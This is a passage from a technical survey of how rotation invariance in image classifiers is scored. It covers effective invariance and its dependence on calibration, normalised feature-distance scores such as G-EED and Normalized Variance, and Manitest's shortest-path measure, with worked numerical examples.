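Deng, Gould and Zheng proposed effective invariance (EI) to combine the predicted class with the confidence. Let p̂ be the confidence on the upright image and p̂_g the confidence on the rotated one. Then

EI = √(p̂ · p̂_g) if the predicted class is the same, and 0 otherwise.

In the example, image 1 scores √(0.95 × 0.60) = 0.75 and image 2 scores 0.70. The predicted class changes for the other three, so they score zero, and the mean over all five images is 0.29. The geometric mean is slightly lower than the ordinary average when the two confidences differ. The ordinary average would give image 1 a score of 0.78. Deng and colleagues report that the choice between the two makes little difference.

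To score a network, they average EI over all test images at 90, 180 and 270 degrees. EI needs no labels.

The table compares the scores on the five images. A random guesser's EI and JS divergence depend on its confidence. The lower figure is for a guesser that always reports 50% for each class and breaks the tie at random, and the higher figure is for one that always reports 100% for a randomly chosen class.

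| Score | Five images | Best value | Needs labels | Random guesser, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | 20 points | 0 | yes | 0 |
| Retained accuracy | 0.67 | 1 | yes | 1.00 |
| Consistency | 40% | 100% | no | 50% |
| Flip probability | 60% | 0% | no | 50% |
| JS divergence | 0.093 | 0 | no | 0 to 0.35 |
| EI | 0.29 | 1 | no | 0.25 to 0.50 |

Deng and colleagues justify EI with four example pairs of outputs:

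| Case | Predicted class | Confidence | EI (higher is better) | JS divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | same | high | 0.630 | 0.076 |
| b | same | low | 0.112 | 0.019 |
| c | different | high | 0 | 0.665 |
| d | different | low | 0 | 0.029 |

EI ranks case a above case b, and JS divergence ranks them the other way round. JS divergence also gives case d a better score than case a, even though the class changes in case d. (The figure draws four classes, but the highest of K probabilities is at least 1/K, so an EI of 0.112 requires nine classes or more. The bars presumably show part of a longer list.)

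Case d is a fair criticism of JS divergence if the predicted class is what matters. Case b is more doubtful, because the two outputs are nearly the same, which is what invariance means, and EI gives them a low score only because the classifier is unsure. Deng and colleagues intend this, since they think a network should score high only if it is confident in the same class both times. They also argue that on difficult images the probabilities are spread over many classes, so two outputs can be close simply because both are flat.

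EI therefore gives a low score to a network that barely responds to its input. The classifier that always answers "cat" with full confidence still has an EI of 1. EI also doesn't distinguish between cases c and d, although a prediction that changes from a near tie is a much smaller failure than one that changes from one confident answer to another. With two classes, a tiny change in the logits can move EI from 0.5 to 0.

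Some evidence suggests that stability and confidence carry related information. *Consistency Calibration* (2024) replaced a network's confidence with the share of slightly altered copies of an image on which its answer stayed the same. When the alterations were random crops and mirror images, this share matched the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 better than the original confidence did. The match worsened with stronger alterations. A quarter turn is a strong alteration for most photographs, so the result gives only limited support to a score that combines stability and confidence.

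### EI and accuracy in 150 ImageNet models

Deng and colleagues computed EI for 150 ImageNet classifiers, from the older VGG networks to recent vision transformers. 100 were trained only on the ImageNet training set, 15 were also trained on large collections of unlabelled images, and 35 were first trained on much larger datasets. The eight test sets were the ImageNet validation set, three versions of ImageNet-V2 (a newly collected copy of the validation set), sketches, artistic renditions, blurred images, and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them.

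They compared EI with accuracy on the same test set using two coefficients. Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a straight line, here after a logit transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100% accuracy. Spearman's ρ compares only the rankings. The table also gives ρ for JS divergence where they report it. This ρ should be strongly negative, since low divergence means high invariance.

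| Test set | EI, r | EI, ρ | JS divergence, ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 0.929 | 0.927 | −0.905 |
| ImageNet-V2, version A | 0.938 | 0.943 | – |
| ImageNet-V2, version B | 0.921 | 0.926 | – |
| ImageNet-V2, version C | 0.927 | 0.932 | – |
| Sketches | 0.915 | 0.897 | +0.148 |
| Artistic renditions | 0.928 | 0.846 | −0.172 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.910 | 0.778 | −0.257 |

On the blurred images, r is about 0.9 and ρ is slightly lower. The caption of the paper's main figure gives ρ as above 0.875, while the text gives both coefficients as above 0.840. For artistic renditions ρ is 0.846, so the text is right and the caption is wrong. Both statements cover only the first six rows of the table, and ImageNet-A falls below both thresholds.

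The correlation also appeared in 90 smaller networks for CIFAR-10, with both coefficients above 0.90 on three test sets. Deng and colleagues found it within single networks too. They tested a ResNet-152, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on many damaged versions of the ImageNet images, and each network had a higher EI on the versions where it was more accurate, with r above 0.93. A tester could therefore use EI to estimate accuracy on unlabeled images.

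Deng and colleagues also tried simpler scores. All of them tracked accuracy on the ImageNet validation set, but the accuracy drop and the Euclidean distance between the probabilities did not track it on sketches, renditions and ImageNet-A. Consistency alone did fairly well, but EI did better than either consistency or average confidence alone.

This comparison does not show that EI is a better measure of invariance, as they conclude, because a score can track accuracy closely for reasons unrelated to rotation. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) tests a score without relying on its correlation with accuracy. It trains a series of networks on increasingly complex transformations and checks whether the score rises along the series, as a good measure of invariance should, whatever happens to accuracy.

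### How calibration changes EI

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. For example, a well-calibrated classifier is right on 80% of the images to which it assigns a confidence of 0.8. Calibration can change without changing the predictions, because multiplying all logits by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest. Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, multiplies the logits by a factor that the developer chooses using a separate set of labelled images.

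Rescaling the logits changes EI even when the network's decisions stay the same. For example, a two-class network whose answer never changes under rotation and whose logits always differ by 2 has a confidence of 1/(1 + e^−2) = 0.88, so its EI is 0.88. Halving all the logits reduces the difference to 1 and lowers EI to 0.73, while doubling the original logits raises EI to 0.98.

The reason is clearer if EI is written as a product:

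EI = consistency × average of √(p̂ · p̂_g) over the images that keep their class.

In the five-image example, EI is 0.40 × 0.73 = 0.29. Only the second factor depends on the scale of the logits. As that scale increases, the factor approaches 1 and EI approaches consistency.

Differences in calibration can give a network a higher EI than another whose predictions change less often. A two-class network whose prediction stays the same on 90% of images after rotation, with a logit difference of 1 throughout, has an EI of 0.66. One whose prediction stays the same on only 80%, with a logit difference of 2, has an EI of 0.70.

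Halving a network's logits makes it look less invariant by EI. But it also halves the rotation consistency index of Karella and colleagues, which makes the network look more invariant. JS divergence also falls to zero if the logits shrink far enough. Of the label-free scores here, only those based on the predicted class or the order of classes are unaffected by rescaling the logits.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current image classifiers are often less confident than their accuracy justifies, while older ones tended to be too confident. It also found that ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, was worse calibrated than the vision transformer on images like those in its training data, and that temperature scaling largely corrected this. Comparing the two architectures by raw EI would therefore mix a difference in calibration with any difference in invariance.

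Calibrating every network first would make the comparison fairer, but EI would then depend on accuracy as well as invariance. Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking* that the average confidence of a perfectly calibrated network equals its accuracy. If two perfectly calibrated networks have accuracies of 70% and 90%, and their outputs do not change under rotation, their EI scores are 0.70 and 0.90 even though they are equally invariant.

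The simplest remedy is to report the two factors of the product separately. The tester has already computed both, and they show whether a low EI comes from changed answers or from low confidence.

### Does higher accuracy go with higher invariance?

Part of the correlation that Deng and colleagues found must come from confidence. Tu and colleagues ranked 173 ImageNet classifiers and 89 models trained on images and text by average confidence, without rotating any images. This ranking correlated with accuracy at ρ = 0.862 on sketches, 0.829 on artistic renditions and 0.756 on ImageNet-A. EI did only slightly better on the same three test sets, at 0.897, 0.846 and 0.778. The gap is much larger on ImageNet-V2, where confidence reached 0.711, against 0.943 for EI on version A. The two studies used different sets of models, so these comparisons are rough, but rotation seems to have added little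 on the harder test sets.

Consistency alone also correlated with accuracy, so confidence does not fully explain the link between invariance and accuracy. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a network that is right on 90% of upright images and 90% of rotated ones must give the same answer for both versions of at least 80% of the images. Training data may explain more of it. Models trained on extra images tended to be both more accurate and more invariant, and larger datasets probably contain more objects at unusual angles, so more data could improve both properties without either causing the other.

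Deng and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold for networks designed to be invariant. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) tested this in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, though they measured consistency instead of EI. They trained four versions of ConvNeXt from scratch on nine datasets: the ordinary network, the same network trained on quarter-turned images, and two versions of ConvNeXt-C4, whose features are equivariant to quarter turns. One of these two lets the classification layer use the orientation of the features, and the other removes it just before that layer.

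| Network | Consistency under quarter turns | Mean accuracy on upright images |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 66% | 57.3% |
| ConvNeXt, trained on rotated images | 90% | 49.5% |
| ConvNeXt-C4, orientation kept | 69% | 67.5% |
| ConvNeXt-C4, orientation removed | 100% by design | 62.5% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is exactly zero. Four networks are too few to establish a general rule, and training on larger datasets might change this result. Still, training on rotated images raised consistency by 24 points and lowered accuracy by almost 8, so greater invariance does not necessarily improve accuracy. The rise in consistency also means that the measure passes the kind of test that *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* proposes.

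One of the main uses Deng and colleagues suggested for EI was ranking models without labels. For this task, Tu and colleagues propose a replacement, SoftmaxCorr, that involves no rotation. It takes a table P with one row of class probabilities per image and computes the matrix C = PᵀP/N, where N is the number of images. C has large diagonal entries if the network is confident and large off-diagonal entries if it splits probability between classes. SoftmaxCorr is the cosine similarity between C and an ideal matrix with the estimated class frequencies on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A network that confidently predicts "cat" for every image scores badly, because all of C's weight falls on one diagonal entry.

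Ranking classifiers by SoftmaxCorr gave an average rank correlation (ρ) of 0.949 with their accuracy ranking over six ImageNet test sets, compared with 0.810 for average confidence. Both correlations were much lower on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection set of tissue images, at 0.420 for SoftmaxCorr and 0.192 for average confidence. Rotation invariance is especially important for tissue images, but a network's confidence on them is a weak indicator of whether its predictions are correct.

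## How is invariance scored from internal features, and normalised across architectures?

Anyone who reuses a network's embedding for another task needs an invariance score computed from the features. The distance between the embeddings of an image and its rotated copy cannot be compared directly across networks, because their embeddings differ in scale. A network whose embeddings move by 3 under rotation may be more invariant than one whose embeddings move by 0.3. Most feature-based scores therefore divide this distance by a measure of how far apart the same network places different images.

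### Why raw distances are not comparable

Suppose a classification layer computes the logits Wz + v from the embedding z. If a programmer multiplies every feature by a constant c and divides W by c, the new logits are

(W/c)(cz) + v = Wz + v,

the same as before. The original and the rescaled network give identical outputs for every image, but with c = 10, all distances between embeddings are ten times as large. By raw Euclidean distance, the rescaled network would look ten times less invariant. Two architectures trained separately may differ by such a factor for reasons that have nothing to do with rotation.

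Cosine distance removes the factor because it depends only on the directions of the two vectors:

d(u, w) = 1 − (u · w) / (‖u‖ ‖w‖).

It is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. The subtracted fraction is the cosine similarity.

Cosine distances are still not comparable between networks, because some networks map all images to nearly the same direction. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) computed embeddings for 5,000 captioned photographs and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. The average was 0.56 for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and 0.47 for the vision transformer in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. For a ResNet with random weights it was 0.99. The average cosine distance between photographs is therefore 0.44 in the trained ResNet-18 and only 0.01 in the untrained network. A rotation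 that moves an embedding by 0.01 moves it by 2% of the average distance between images in the trained network, but by 100% of that distance in the untrained one.

Liang and colleagues call this the cone effect and trace it mainly to the non-linear functions between layers. They prove that a layer with random weights, followed by a ReLU (which sets negative values to zero), very likely reduces the angle between two vectors unless they already point in nearly the same direction. Deeper networks therefore tend to have narrower cones. The effect also appeared with random noise as input, so it doesn't require the images to have anything in common.

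Cosine distance also depends on where the origin lies. Subtracting a constant vector μ from every embedding and adding Wμ to the bias v leaves the logits and all Euclidean distances unchanged, but it changes the angles between embeddings. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) grouped the features of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, into clusters. The average cosine similarity between cluster centres was 0.298 before the mean was subtracted and −0.001 afterwards.

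Raw cosine distance can also rank models differently from a score that takes other images into account. Elphick and colleagues scored twelve pathology models by cosine distance and by how many of a patch's nearest neighbours remained after rotation. PathDino came first and Virchow last by neighbours, but Hibou-L came first (0.016) and Phikon2 last (0.145) by cosine distance. Neighbour overlap depends only on the order of distances, so multiplying all features by c does not affect it. Hibou-L's small distance may mean that its features are stable or that it places all tissue patches close together. The typical distance between unrelated patches would help to distinguish these explanations, but Elphick and colleagues do not report it.

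### Dividing by the distance between unrelated images

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, include that typical distance in their score, which they used to compare a ResNet-18 with a vision transformer:

invariance = (b − d) / b.

Here d is the cosine distance between the embeddings of an image and its transformed version, and b is the baseline distance between the embeddings of an image and the transformed version of an unrelated image. The score is 1 if the transformation leaves the direction of the embedding unchanged and 0 if it moves the embedding by the baseline distance.

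Normalising by the distance between unrelated images can change which network ranks as more invariant. Suppose rotation moves network A's embeddings by d = 0.20 and network B's by d = 0.15, and unrelated images are 0.80 apart in A and 0.30 apart in B. B is more invariant by raw distance, but A has the higher normalised score, with (0.80 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.75 against (0.30 − 0.15)/0.30 = 0.50 for B. This is because rotation moves an embedding by a quarter of the distance between unrelated images in A and by half of that distance in B.

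The score is negative when d is larger than b, meaning the rotated copy is farther from its original than the comparison image is. This can happen by chance if the comparison image is similar to the original, such as another photograph of the same breed of dog. Bouchacourt and colleagues describe b as the distance between two randomly selected samples and report how the score is distributed over pairs, with at most 10,000 comparisons. If every pair has its own b, a few similar pairs can pull the mean down sharply. For example, with d = 0.20, a baseline of 0.80 gives a score of 0.75 and a baseline of 0.10 gives −1.00, so the mean is −0.13. Averaging the two baselines first gives b = 0.45 and a score of 0.56. If d does not depend on b, averaging the scores never gives a higher result than averaging the baselines first.

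Distances between random images vary widely. Zöllner, Motiwala and colleagues (2026), in *Transformation Behavior of Images in Latent Space*, used a similar normalisation for seven networks on tissue images, though they tested flips, crops and colour changes instead of rotations. They found that the variance of the distance to a random image was of the same magnitude as its mean. They divided by the average distance, which avoids unusually small baselines.

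Zöllner and colleagues also left the random comparison image untransformed, whereas Bouchacourt and colleagues transformed it because a transformation may change the whole distribution of embeddings. For example, rotation by 45 degrees adds four black corners to every image, which may push all rotated images in the same direction. Suppose unrelated upright images are 0.40 apart, an upright image is 0.60 from an unrelated rotated one, and it is 0.45 from its own rotated copy. The score is −0.13 with the upright baseline and 0.25 with the rotated one. The second score is positive because the rotated copy is still closer to its original than unrelated rotated images are.

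An untransformed baseline can also give a network too high a score. For example, a version of the ResNet-18 tested by Liang and colleagues could map every rotated image to a single vector, pointing in the average direction of the upright embeddings. The rotated embeddings would then contain no information about their images. If the upright embeddings all have length 1 and an average similarity of 0.56, the average distance between them is 0.44, but their average distance from the single vector is 1 − √0.56 = 0.25. The untransformed baseline therefore gives a score of (0.44 − 0.25)/0.44 = 0.43. With a rotated baseline, b and d are both 0.25, which gives the correct score of 0.

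### Comparing a whole orbit with its average

The scores so far treat the upright image as the reference. For tissue slides and galaxies, it makes more sense to compare all orientations with their average. Kvinge and colleagues do this in the G-empirical equivariance deviation (G-EED), a family of scores with the general form

E(f, G) = 1/(|D||G|) Σ_x Σ_g m(f(gx), g f̂(x)),

where D is the set of test images, G is the group of rotations and m is a distance. The reference f̂(x) is the average output over those rotations that should leave the output unchanged. For invariance, this means every rotation in the group, so f̂(x) is the average over the orbit. For feature maps that should turn with the image, only the rotation by zero degrees qualifies, so f̂(x) is simply f(x). Lower values mean more invariance or equivariance.

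The latent form applies this to the embedding f1(x):

E_latent = (1/M) · 1/(|D||G|) Σ_x Σ_g m(f1(gx), f̂1(x)).

The normaliser M is the average distance between the embeddings of different images, so it serves as the baseline distance b. Scaling all features by a factor c scales both M and the Euclidean distances in the sum by c, so the score stays the same.

Suppose the four quarter turns of an image have the embeddings (3, 0), (4, 1), (5, 0) and (4, −1). Their average is (4, 0), and each is 1 away from it. If M is 5, the latent G-EED is 0.20. The three rotated embeddings are on average 1.61 away from the upright one at (3, 0), so using the upright image as the reference would give 0.32 instead.

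A network without invariance can have a latent G-EED well below 1. Suppose the n embeddings in an orbit are as far from one another as unrelated images, with every distance equal to M. Each is then M√((n − 1)/(2n)) from their average, which gives a score of 0.61 for the four rotations of C4 and 0.66 for the eight of C8. A score of 0.60 under C8 would therefore be poor, even though it may look like a 40% reduction.

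The softmax form measures the class probabilities instead, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence from each rotated output to the orbit average:

E_softmax = 1/(|D||G|) Σ_x Σ_g KL(f(gx) ‖ f̂(x)).

For an orbit of two images, this is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For eight images, it cannot exceed ln 8, or 2.08. It needs no M, because multiplying the features by c and dividing W by c leaves the probabilities unchanged. However, like other scores based on probabilities, it depends on calibration.

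The channelwise form tests whether the feature maps inside a convolutional network turn with the image. At layer ℓ, with C maps (channels), the distance is

m = −(1/C) Σ_i S([f_ℓ(gx)]_i, g[f_ℓ(x)]_i),

where S is the cosine similarity and i numbers the maps. The best possible score is −1. This form compares each map only with the map of the same number. An equivariant network with every filter in four orientations would therefore score badly, because a quarter turn also reorders its maps. For networks designed this way, Kvinge and colleagues match the maps according to the known reordering. An ordinary network might learn a reordering of its own, which the channelwise score would miss.

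These scores take little compute. Kvinge and colleagues used 50 random images for the average and 200 for M, and found that using more evaluation images made no substantial difference. With the eight rotations in C8, 50 images require only 400 runs of the network.

### A ranking that changes with the normaliser

Kvinge and colleagues trained ten ordinary convolutional networks and ten C8-equivariant ones on randomly rotated handwritten digits, leaving out the 9. All of them exceeded 98% accuracy. The C8 networks were more invariant by the Euclidean latent score, the softmax score and the unnormalised cosine similarity. Dividing the cosine similarity by the normaliser M reversed the result, so that the ordinary networks scored as more invariant.

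They suggest two explanations. One is that the C8 design may not suit cosine similarity, because it enforces exact equivariance, including in the lengths of the vectors, which cosine similarity ignores. The other is that C8 networks pull the rotated versions of an image closer together, while ordinary networks push different images farther apart.

The reversal must come from the difference in how far apart the networks place unrelated images. The two cosine scores have the same numerator, so only M can change their order. The constraint on length could at most help explain why M differs between the two kinds of network, or why the cosine and Euclidean scores disagree.

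The definition of M under cosine similarity may also have contributed. Kvinge and colleagues define it as the average cosine similarity between different images, not the average cosine distance, so the score is a ratio of similarities with a minus sign. An invented example shows why this matters:

| | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity within an orbit | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Similarity between unrelated images | 0.60 | 0.30 |
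| Ratio of similarities, with minus sign (lower is better) | −1.65 | −3.17 |
| Ratio of distances (lower is better) | 0.025 | 0.071 |

Q scores better on the ratio of similarities, but P scores better on the ratio of distances. Similarities within an orbit are close to 1 in both networks, so the ratio of similarities depends almost entirely on M. That ratio also becomes unusable when M is near zero, and the average similarity of the DINOv2 cluster centres was near zero after centring. The published reversal might disappear if the score used cosine distances. Until someone tests this, the reversal is weak evidence that ordinary networks have the more invariant features.

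It is still good evidence that a single normalised number can hide how two networks differ. In a search for the most similar tissue patch, small movement under rotation and wide spacing between patches both help, so the ratio of movement to spacing is informative. A developer who wants to know whether built-in equivariance keeps the features of an image's rotated copies close together needs to look at the movement separately.

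### Scoring one unit at a time

A score for the whole embedding does not show which features respond to rotation. Other scores therefore evaluate each unit (a single number in a layer's output) separately. They similarly compare how much the unit varies under rotation with how much it varies between images.

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, defined such a score long before vision transformers existed. They say that a unit fires when its value exceeds a threshold, and they set each unit's threshold so that it fires on 1% of random inputs. They then find the inputs to which the unit responds most strongly, transform them slightly, for instance by rotations of less than 15 degrees, and record how often it still fires. The score is

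S = L / G,

where L is the firing rate on the transformed inputs and G is the rate on random inputs, normally 0.01. A face detector that still fires on 60% of the rotated faces scores 0.60/0.01 = 60, and the maximum is 100. A unit that fires on everything would have L = G = 1 and a score of only 1, so the division keeps unresponsive units from looking invariant.

Goodfellow and colleagues score a network by averaging S over the best-scoring proportion p of the units in its deepest layer. They leave out the rest because different groups of units may be invariant to different transformations. The result therefore depends on p, and a network with a few highly invariant units can outscore one whose units are all fairly invariant.

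They tested the score on artificial stripe patterns and on video, in which neighbouring frames serve as transformed versions of one another. The two tests agreed closely for translation but less closely for rotation. The rotation videos were filmed with a camera turned by hand, which also introduced small amounts of other movement.

*Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* criticises the choice of 1% as unjustified and notes that the paper gives no method for choosing p. It also argues that the idea of firing has limited value for modern networks. Its alternative, the Normalized Variance, needs no threshold. For each unit, the tester fills a table with one row per image and one column per rotation, then computes

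NV = (average variance within rows) / (average variance within columns).

The variance within a row comes from rotating one image, and the variance within a column comes from changing the image at a fixed angle. Suppose a unit gives the values 2, 4, 2, 4 for one image at the four quarter turns and 8, 6, 8, 6 for another. The variance within each row is 1.33. The variances within the columns are 18, 2, 18 and 2, with an average of 10. NV is therefore 1.33/10, or 0.13, so rotation changes this unit's output much less than changing the image does.

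An NV of 0 means that the unit is invariant, and an NV of 1 means that rotating an image changes the unit's value as much as swapping the image does. If a unit is dead, meaning that it always gives the same value, both variances are zero and the ratio is undefined. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* sets NV to 1 in this case, so that units that don't respond to the input don't improve a network's score. If only the variance between images is zero, NV is infinite. This can happen near the border of images with black backgrounds, where a unit may respond only after a transformation has moved part of the object there.

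Very small denominators can distort the score of a feature map, which contains one value for every position. Suppose the variance from rotation is 1 and the variance from images is 10 at a central position, while at the border they are 0.1 and 0.001. The ratios are 0.1 and 100, which average about 50. Averaging each variance over positions before dividing gives 0.55/5.0005, or about 0.11. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* recommends averaging first, so that positions with very small denominators don't dominate the score.

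Variance summarises a unit's values poorly if they fall into separate groups, for example because the unit responds to only some classes. The same paper therefore offers a version that replaces each variance with the average distance between all pairs of values.

The normalised scores have different scales. In the last column below, "no invariance" means that rotated versions of an image differ as much as unrelated images do.

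| Score | Divides by | Perfect invariance | No invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b − d)/b | distance to an unrelated, transformed image | 1 | 0 |
| Latent G-EED, Euclidean, C8 | average distance between images | 0 | about 0.66 |
| S = L/G | firing rate on random inputs | 100 | 1 |
| Normalized Variance | variance between images | 0 | 1 |

### What normalising does not fix

Dividing by a baseline removes a factor c common to all features, but it does not correct for uneven rescaling. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that a linear layer can undo any invertible linear transformation of the features before it. Suppose rotation changes an embedding by (0, 1) and a typical unrelated image differs from it by (4, 3). The distances are 1 and 5, giving a ratio of 0.20. Multiplying the second feature by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights for that feature by 10 changes the distances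 to 10 and 30.3 and raises the ratio to 0.33, without changing any prediction.

Rescaling individual units does not affect Normalized Variance, because each unit has its own denominator. However, averaging over units then gives a unit that has no effect on the predicted class as much weight as one that determines it. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues that scores comparing networks should be invariant to scaling all features by the same factor, but need not be invariant to scaling features individually. That seems reasonable for embeddings that other programs use directly, since multiplying one feature by ten changes the results of a nearest-neighbour search.

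Networks with different numbers of features are also hard to compare. Kvinge and colleagues compare four networks directly because all of them have embeddings of 2,048 numbers, and warn that they could not directly compare a ResNet50, an AlexNet, a DenseNet121 and LeViT192 (a transformer with convolutional layers). They do not give a detailed reason, but one problem is that the same ratio means different things in different dimensions. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed, and rotation moves an embedding half as far as the average distance between images. With two features, about 18% of unrelated images are closer to the original than its rotated copy is. With ten features, the share is below 1%, because distances between random points vary less, relative to their average, as the number of dimensions grows. Features in real networks are correlated, so the effective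 number of dimensions is smaller than the length of the embedding and may differ even between networks with embeddings of equal length.

Testers of vision transformers must also choose which vector to measure. Some models pass the class token to the classification layer, while others, such as the Swin Transformer, use the average of the patch vectors. According to *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025), averaging is inherently invariant to translation, and the class token can become so through training. Averaging does not guarantee invariance to rotation, because rotation also turns the contents of each patch. A tester who instead joins all the patch vectors into one long vector will record a large distance even if rotation only moves them to new places in the grid.

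Bouchacourt and colleagues describe their transformer embedding only as the output of a software library's "forward features" method, so readers have to check the library to learn which vector was measured. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) plotted the cosine similarity between upright and rotated letters for four image encoders. They used the class token for CLIP and DINOv2, a learned weighted average for SigLIP, and a plain average of the image vectors for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Similarity fell most steeply for DINOv2. Because they did not normalise the similarities, the steeper fall could mean that DINOv2 is less invariant, that it spreads different letters farther apart, or that its class token behaves differently from an average.

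A network with built-in equivariance can be perfectly invariant at its output but appear not to be if its features are measured one step too early. *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (2026) explains that parts of the class token in such a transformer change in a known way when the image turns. Just before classification, the network converts these parts into quantities that do not change, such as their lengths. The distance between the class tokens of the original and rotated images is therefore non-zero before this step and zero after it. *SEIS* (2026) instead tests whether a linear map connects the features of the original and transformed images, so predictable changes do not count as lost information.

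The baseline also depends on the images. If rotation moves embeddings by 0.10, a varied collection with b = 0.80 scores 0.88, while a collection of dog photographs with b = 0.30 scores 0.67. The mix of classes matters too. In a test set with two equally common classes, half of all random pairs belong to the same class, compared with one in a thousand for ImageNet. When Kvinge and colleagues tested networks on images unlike the networks' training data, they computed M from the new images because they were considering networks reused for a new task without retraining. Computing M from the training data would instead have shown whether rotation moves the new images' embeddings far by the standards of the old task.

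The denominator can also be the network's response to generic transformations of an image, rather than a comparison between unrelated images. In *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021) used this denominator to measure networks' relative response to smooth deformations, R. Across 15 architectures on CIFAR-10, test error closely tracked R, at roughly 0.2√R, while stability to deformations alone did not correlate strongly with performance. As with EI, this correlation does not validate the score, and smooth deformations are not rotations. But a similar denominator could help to distinguish a network that is stable under rotation in particular from one that responds weakly to every small change.

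### What a fair comparison should report

A comparison of architectures should give d and b separately, along with their ratio, so readers can see whether network A beats network B because rotation moves its embeddings less or because it places different images farther apart. It should also state how many pairs went into b, whether the comparison images were rotated, and whether the tester averaged the distances before or after dividing. All networks should be tested on the same images at the same angles, with the same corner handling and interpolation.

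Invariance should be measured on the feature vector that the next stage of the system receives. For a classifier, this is the input to the final layer, after any averaging or conversion to invariant quantities. For an image search system, it is the vector stored in the search index. The report should name this vector and give its length.

A paper that reports an invariance score should also name the distance used, because cosine and Euclidean scores are on different scales. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance. Networks A and B, which scored 0.75 and 0.50 with cosine distances, would score 0.50 and 0.29 with Euclidean distances if their embeddings had length 1. The order stays the same in this example, but a score of 0.50 in one paper could describe a much more invariant network than the same score in another.

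A useful companion score is the share of unrelated images, rotated by the same angle, whose features are closer to the original's than those of its own rotated copy. This share can be compared between 768-dimensional and 2,048-dimensional features, although it still depends on the image collection. An untrained copy of each architecture serves as a control, since a high invariance score with random weights suggests that features can score well just by being insensitive to their input.

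A ranking of networks by invariance is more trustworthy if different reasonable distances give the same order. Kvinge and colleagues compared four networks on mirror images. SimCLR, which is trained to give an image and its altered copies similar embeddings, was the most invariant by both the Euclidean and the cosine score. The rank of DINO, also trained without labels, relative to two networks trained with labels depended on the score.

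## How small a rotation can change the predicted class?

Most of the scores so far average over angles, so a classifier can score well and still fail on every image at some angle. Suppose a classifier is wrong on every image within an 18-degree band of angles, whose position varies from image to image, and right at all other angles. Its average accuracy is 95%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero, because it classifies no image correctly at every angle. A second classifier that is right at all angles on 95% of images, and wrong at all angles on the rest, scores 95% on both measures. A camera that rolls while filming will eventually pass through the angles where the first classifier fails, so the second is much safer for that use.

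### The shortest path to a changed label

Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, proposed an early score of this kind. They transform an image further and further until the predicted label changes, and record how far they had to go. For a classifier f and an image I, the score is

Δ(I; f) = min d(I, I_τ) / ‖I‖, over all transformations τ for which f(I_τ) ≠ f(I).

Here I_τ is the transformed image and ‖I‖ is the Euclidean length of the image's pixel values. The classifier's overall score is the average over many images, computed without labels, and a higher score means more invariance.

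Fawzi and Frossard treat all transformed versions of an image as points on a curved surface, and define the distance d as the length of the shortest path along it from I to I_τ. An angle would not work because they also wanted to combine rotations with shifts and changes of size, which have no common unit. The ordinary pixel distance between I and I_τ does not work either, because once a thin digit no longer overlaps its original position, that distance stays the same however much further the digit moves.

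For rotation alone, the surface is a closed loop, and there are only two directions to go. The length of the path to the angle θ is approximately the sum of many small image changes:

d(I, I_θ) ≈ ‖I_δ − I‖ + ‖I_2δ − I_δ‖ + … + ‖I_θ − I_(θ−δ)‖,

where δ is a small step. Apart from the effects of interpolation and lost corners, every step has the same length, because each is the same small turn applied to an already turned copy. The score is then the smallest label-changing angle, times the image change per degree, divided by ‖I‖. Suppose an image has a norm of 10 and changes by 0.8 per degree, and its label changes at 25 degrees in one direction and at 40 in the other. The score is 25 × 0.8 / 10 = 2.0. A rounder image with the same norm that changes by only 0.2 per degree would score 0.5 at the same 25 degrees, so the score cannot be read as an angle.

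With several kinds of transformation, many paths are possible. Manitest lays a grid over the possible transformations and searches outwards from the unchanged image in order of distance, stopping at the first transformation that changes the predicted label. The grid was coarse for rotation, with steps of 9 degrees.

Fawzi and Frossard compared four classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Two were support vector machines, an older type of classifier, one with a linear boundary between classes and one with a curved boundary. The third was a small convolutional network, and the fourth used a scattering transform, a fixed set of filters designed so that their output changes little when an image is slightly deformed.

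| | Linear | Curved | Convolutional | Scattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 8.4% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Score, shifts | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Score, rotation and size | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Score, all three | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The last two classifiers have almost the same error but clearly different scores for shifts. With rotation and size, the difference shrinks to 0.1 and changes sign, so the digits give little evidence that equally accurate classifiers differ in rotation invariance. CIFAR-10 gives better evidence, because a three-layer network scored much higher than a two-layer one on all three groups of transformations, although their errors were similar (22.7% and 25.0%). Adding distorted copies of the digits to the training data raised the curved classifier's score for all three transformations by about 50%, above that of the convolutional network trained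 without such copies.

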